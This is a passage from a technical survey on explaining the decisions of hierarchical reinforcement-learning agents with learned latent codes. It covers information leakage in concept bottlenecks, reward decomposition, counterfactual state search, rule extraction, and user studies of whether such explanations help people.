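According to Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, the cause is that training requires each part of the middle layer to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from containing anything else. In the worst case, a part could encode the entire image and still satisfy the requirement. They add a penalty,

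KL(p(z_j|x) ‖ q(z_j|c_j))

where z_j is the part of the layer assigned to concept c_j, and x is the input. The penalty is small if the concept alone is enough to predict what that part contains. It requires labels for the concepts, so nobody could apply it directly to codes without names.

HDNO's latent vectors and LDPP's weighted strategies can hold much more information than the names given to them convey. An engineer could test for this by swapping two vectors from the same group in the same conversation. If both belong to "recommending", but one leads the system to recommend a museum and the other a nightclub, the vectors contain information that the name leaves out.

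Discrete codes reduce leakage but don't always remove it. Parisini and colleagues treat yes-or-no concepts as free of leakage if the two stages are trained separately, because only the answers pass from the first stage to the second. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can together capture more about an image than one might expect. Both can be right because one answer contains very little information, but many together can identify the input. A LaRL code, which has 10 trillion possible values, could therefore contain a great deal of information about the conversation besides the act.

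*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also counts bypasses as a source of leakage. The attention in Hudeček and Dušek's system was one such bypass.

### Why the high-level policy chose the code

Even if swapping code 7 stops the agent from booking, and the name "book" describes the change well, the engineer still has to explain why the high-level policy chose code 7. Several methods can help explain that choice.

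If the agent estimates how much reward each option will lead to, as the option-critic does, the engineer can compare the estimates. *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (2022) proposes a similar method. The method calculates the probability of success for each low-level task and for the whole task, and presents the results in sentences for people without technical knowledge.

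Such a comparison faithfully explains a choice only if the agent chose by comparing those numbers, which LaRL, HDNO and LDPP don't do.

A single value also hides what it consists of. An option might be worth 0.8 because it is fast or because it is safe. Reward decomposition addresses this by splitting the reward into named parts and estimating the future value of each part separately:

Q(s,a) = Σ_k Q_k(s,a)

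In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied reward decomposition to a robot arm that has to pick up cubes, not bowls, in a set order of colours. Each high-level action grasps whatever is at one point in the camera image, and the robot chooses the point with the highest total value.

| Point | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
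| Chosen point, on a blue cube | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Point A, also on a blue cube | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
| Point B, on a red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

The robot preferred the chosen point to B because the point's advantage of 0.540 for colour outweighed its disadvantage of 0.229 for shape. It preferred the chosen point to A because the point's advantage of 0.090 for shape outweighed its disadvantage of 0.020 for colour. These explanations accurately describe the final step of the decision, in which the robot adds up these numbers and picks the largest total. They don't explain how the networks produced the numbers.

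Mistakes can also occur after the decision. Lu and colleagues passed the figures to a language model so that people could ask it questions, but their printed example gives the wrong differences for shape. For example, the difference from A appears as −0.09 instead of +0.09. A language model using that figure would generate an explanation in which shape counted against the chosen point, when shape was the only thing in its favour.

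Rietz, Magg and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations*, studied a robot controlled by a two-level agent that has to visit two places while avoiding an obstacle. The upper level picks one of 121 points on a map as a goal, and the lower level moves towards it. The designers defined these goals, so no one had to work out what they meant. Rietz and colleagues split the lower level's reward into one part for navigation and another for avoiding the obstacle.

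They show that knowing the goal makes these values easier to interpret. When the obstacle is between the agent and its goal, the agent goes south, and the values show that it accepts slower progress to avoid the penalty. When the goal is on the other side, the agent goes east, and the obstacle hardly matters. An observer who didn't know the goal couldn't tell whether a low value for the obstacle was reasonable or meant the agent had failed to detect it.

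However, the experiment explains only the agent's movements, not its choice of goal. The framework also allows the upper level's reward to be split, but Rietz and colleagues gave that level a single reward. They also found that the lower level's value estimates kept changing drastically long after the agent was succeeding in almost every attempt, so stopping training a little earlier could have produced a different explanation for the same move.

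Another approach is to ask what would have changed the agent's mind. Saulières notes that such counterfactual explanations are under-represented in work on reinforcement learning. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, search for the smallest change to the state that leads the policy to a different action:

s* = argmin d(s,s′), over all states s′ where π(s′) ≠ π(s)

Here π(s) is the action that the policy takes in state s. The distance d is the sum of the differences in numerical features, such as position, plus one for each non-numerical feature that differs. The search begins with states that differ by one step and works outwards. It evaluates the policy itself at every state, so the result is exact.

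One test used a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger. When the taxi was on the passenger's square, the trained policy chose to pick the passenger up. Moving the taxi one square or moving the passenger elsewhere changed that choice, but changing the destination didn't. This is good evidence that the policy chose to pick up the passenger because the taxi and passenger were on the same square.

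The search also finds the set of connected states around the original one in which the agent takes the same action. This set contained three states for the pickup and 125 when the trained taxi was driving south towards a passenger. A taxi with a partly trained policy wrongly drove north from the same state where the trained one drove south. Its set contained only that state, so any small change to the state would have changed the action.

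Elashkin and Grumberg tested ordinary actions, but the method needs only a policy that gives one output for each state. For the booking agent, an engineer could replace the action with the code and use features such as whether the user has named a day. The search might find that removing the day is enough to change code 7 to code 3. That would connect the choice of code to something the user said, but it wouldn't explain why training made the day matter.

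This method would be harder to apply to a conversation than to the taxi, because someone has to choose the features. For example, if the engineer removed "Friday" from HDNO's record of the user's wishes but left it in the user's message, the policy would receive contradictory inputs that never occur in practice, and its response might explain little about normal conversations.

An engineer can fit rules to the policy to understand all of its choices, not just one. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) do this in *ORCAID* for policies with continuous actions, such as how hard a car accelerates. They collect situations that the agent encounters, add small variations, and record what the policy does in each. A decision tree then divides the situations into regions and fits a simple formula to the actions in each region. For example, a rule might be that the car accelerates at a certain rate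 if a weighted sum of its position and speed is below a threshold.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested this on nine control tasks, without options. For an agent with discrete codes, the rules would be simpler, such as "choose code 7 if the user has named a day and the search found a train". The engineer could easily count how often the rule and the policy pick the same code, but they can agree for different reasons. If users who have named a day also tend to have written more messages, the policy may be responding to the length of the conversation rather than the day. To find out, the engineer would have to test the policy on short conversations in which the user names the day immediately.

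A small set of rules can still be hard to understand. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measure interpretability mainly by the number of parameters, and also ask a language model to judge it. But a weighted sum of eight features may have few parameters and still mean little to a reader.

### Whether the explanation helps a person

*Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022) provides direct evidence that people can benefit from knowing what a recommended action is for. Participants played two games with a system that sometimes recommended poor moves. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw an explanation based on either causal links or subgoals.

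All three kinds of advice helped people recognise good recommendations. Participants given subgoal explanations avoided more of the bad ones and performed the task significantly better. The result on bad recommendations is especially important for trust, because when the system is right, someone who follows it blindly does as well as someone who understands it. A study therefore has to include mistakes to tell the two apart.

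*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines reward decomposition, which explains an agent's decisions by their sources of reward, with summaries that show what the agent does in important situations. In two user studies, reward decomposition was more useful than the summaries for identifying what the agents prioritised. Adding the summaries improved people's understanding further when the agents' preferences differed only slightly.

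None of these studies gave people the name of a code or option that an agent had learned without labels. The closest evidence on learned codes comes from the crowd naming study for LAED, which tested whether people could recognise what a code stood for but not whether knowing this helped them.

Studies of other explanations offer designs that would suit learned codes:

- **Finding the cause of a failure.** *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 37 people to receive explanations and 33 to receive none, to compare how well they could identify why an agent had failed.
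- **Predicting the next move.** In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 people predicted an agent's next move without an explanation and then with one. They also looked for false statements in the explanations.
- **Identifying the motive.** *xSRL* (2024) recruited 270 people for studies that asked what an agent would do, whether it would succeed, and whether it had acted to reach its goal, avoid a risk or respond to an attack.

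When testing whether a code helps people predict an agent's behaviour, it is safer to randomly assign who sees the explanation. If everyone predicts first without it and then with it, some of the improvement may come from practice.

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that there is no known objective way to determine an agent's "true" subgoal, so researchers who ask people to predict it have nothing to check the answers against. If the agent uses options, researchers can check the answers against its log of which option it chose. But if swapping the option barely changes the agent's behaviour, a participant who names it correctly has learned to predict little more than a label.

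Even when an option influences behaviour, a person who correctly predicts the option may still be wrong about what the agent will do. In new layouts, Kobayashi and colleagues' simulated ant usually missed the colour its code was named after. Researchers should therefore ask people to predict what the agent will do as well as which code it will choose.

For the booking agent, researchers could randomly assign people to see only the conversation, the conversation with the name of the chosen code, or the conversation with the name of a randomly selected code. Everyone would predict the agent's next response and say whether an operator should step in. If people who saw the real names did no better than those who saw only the conversation, the names would have no practical value for this task. If people trusted the random names as much as the real ones, the names would be increasing their confidence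 without informing them.
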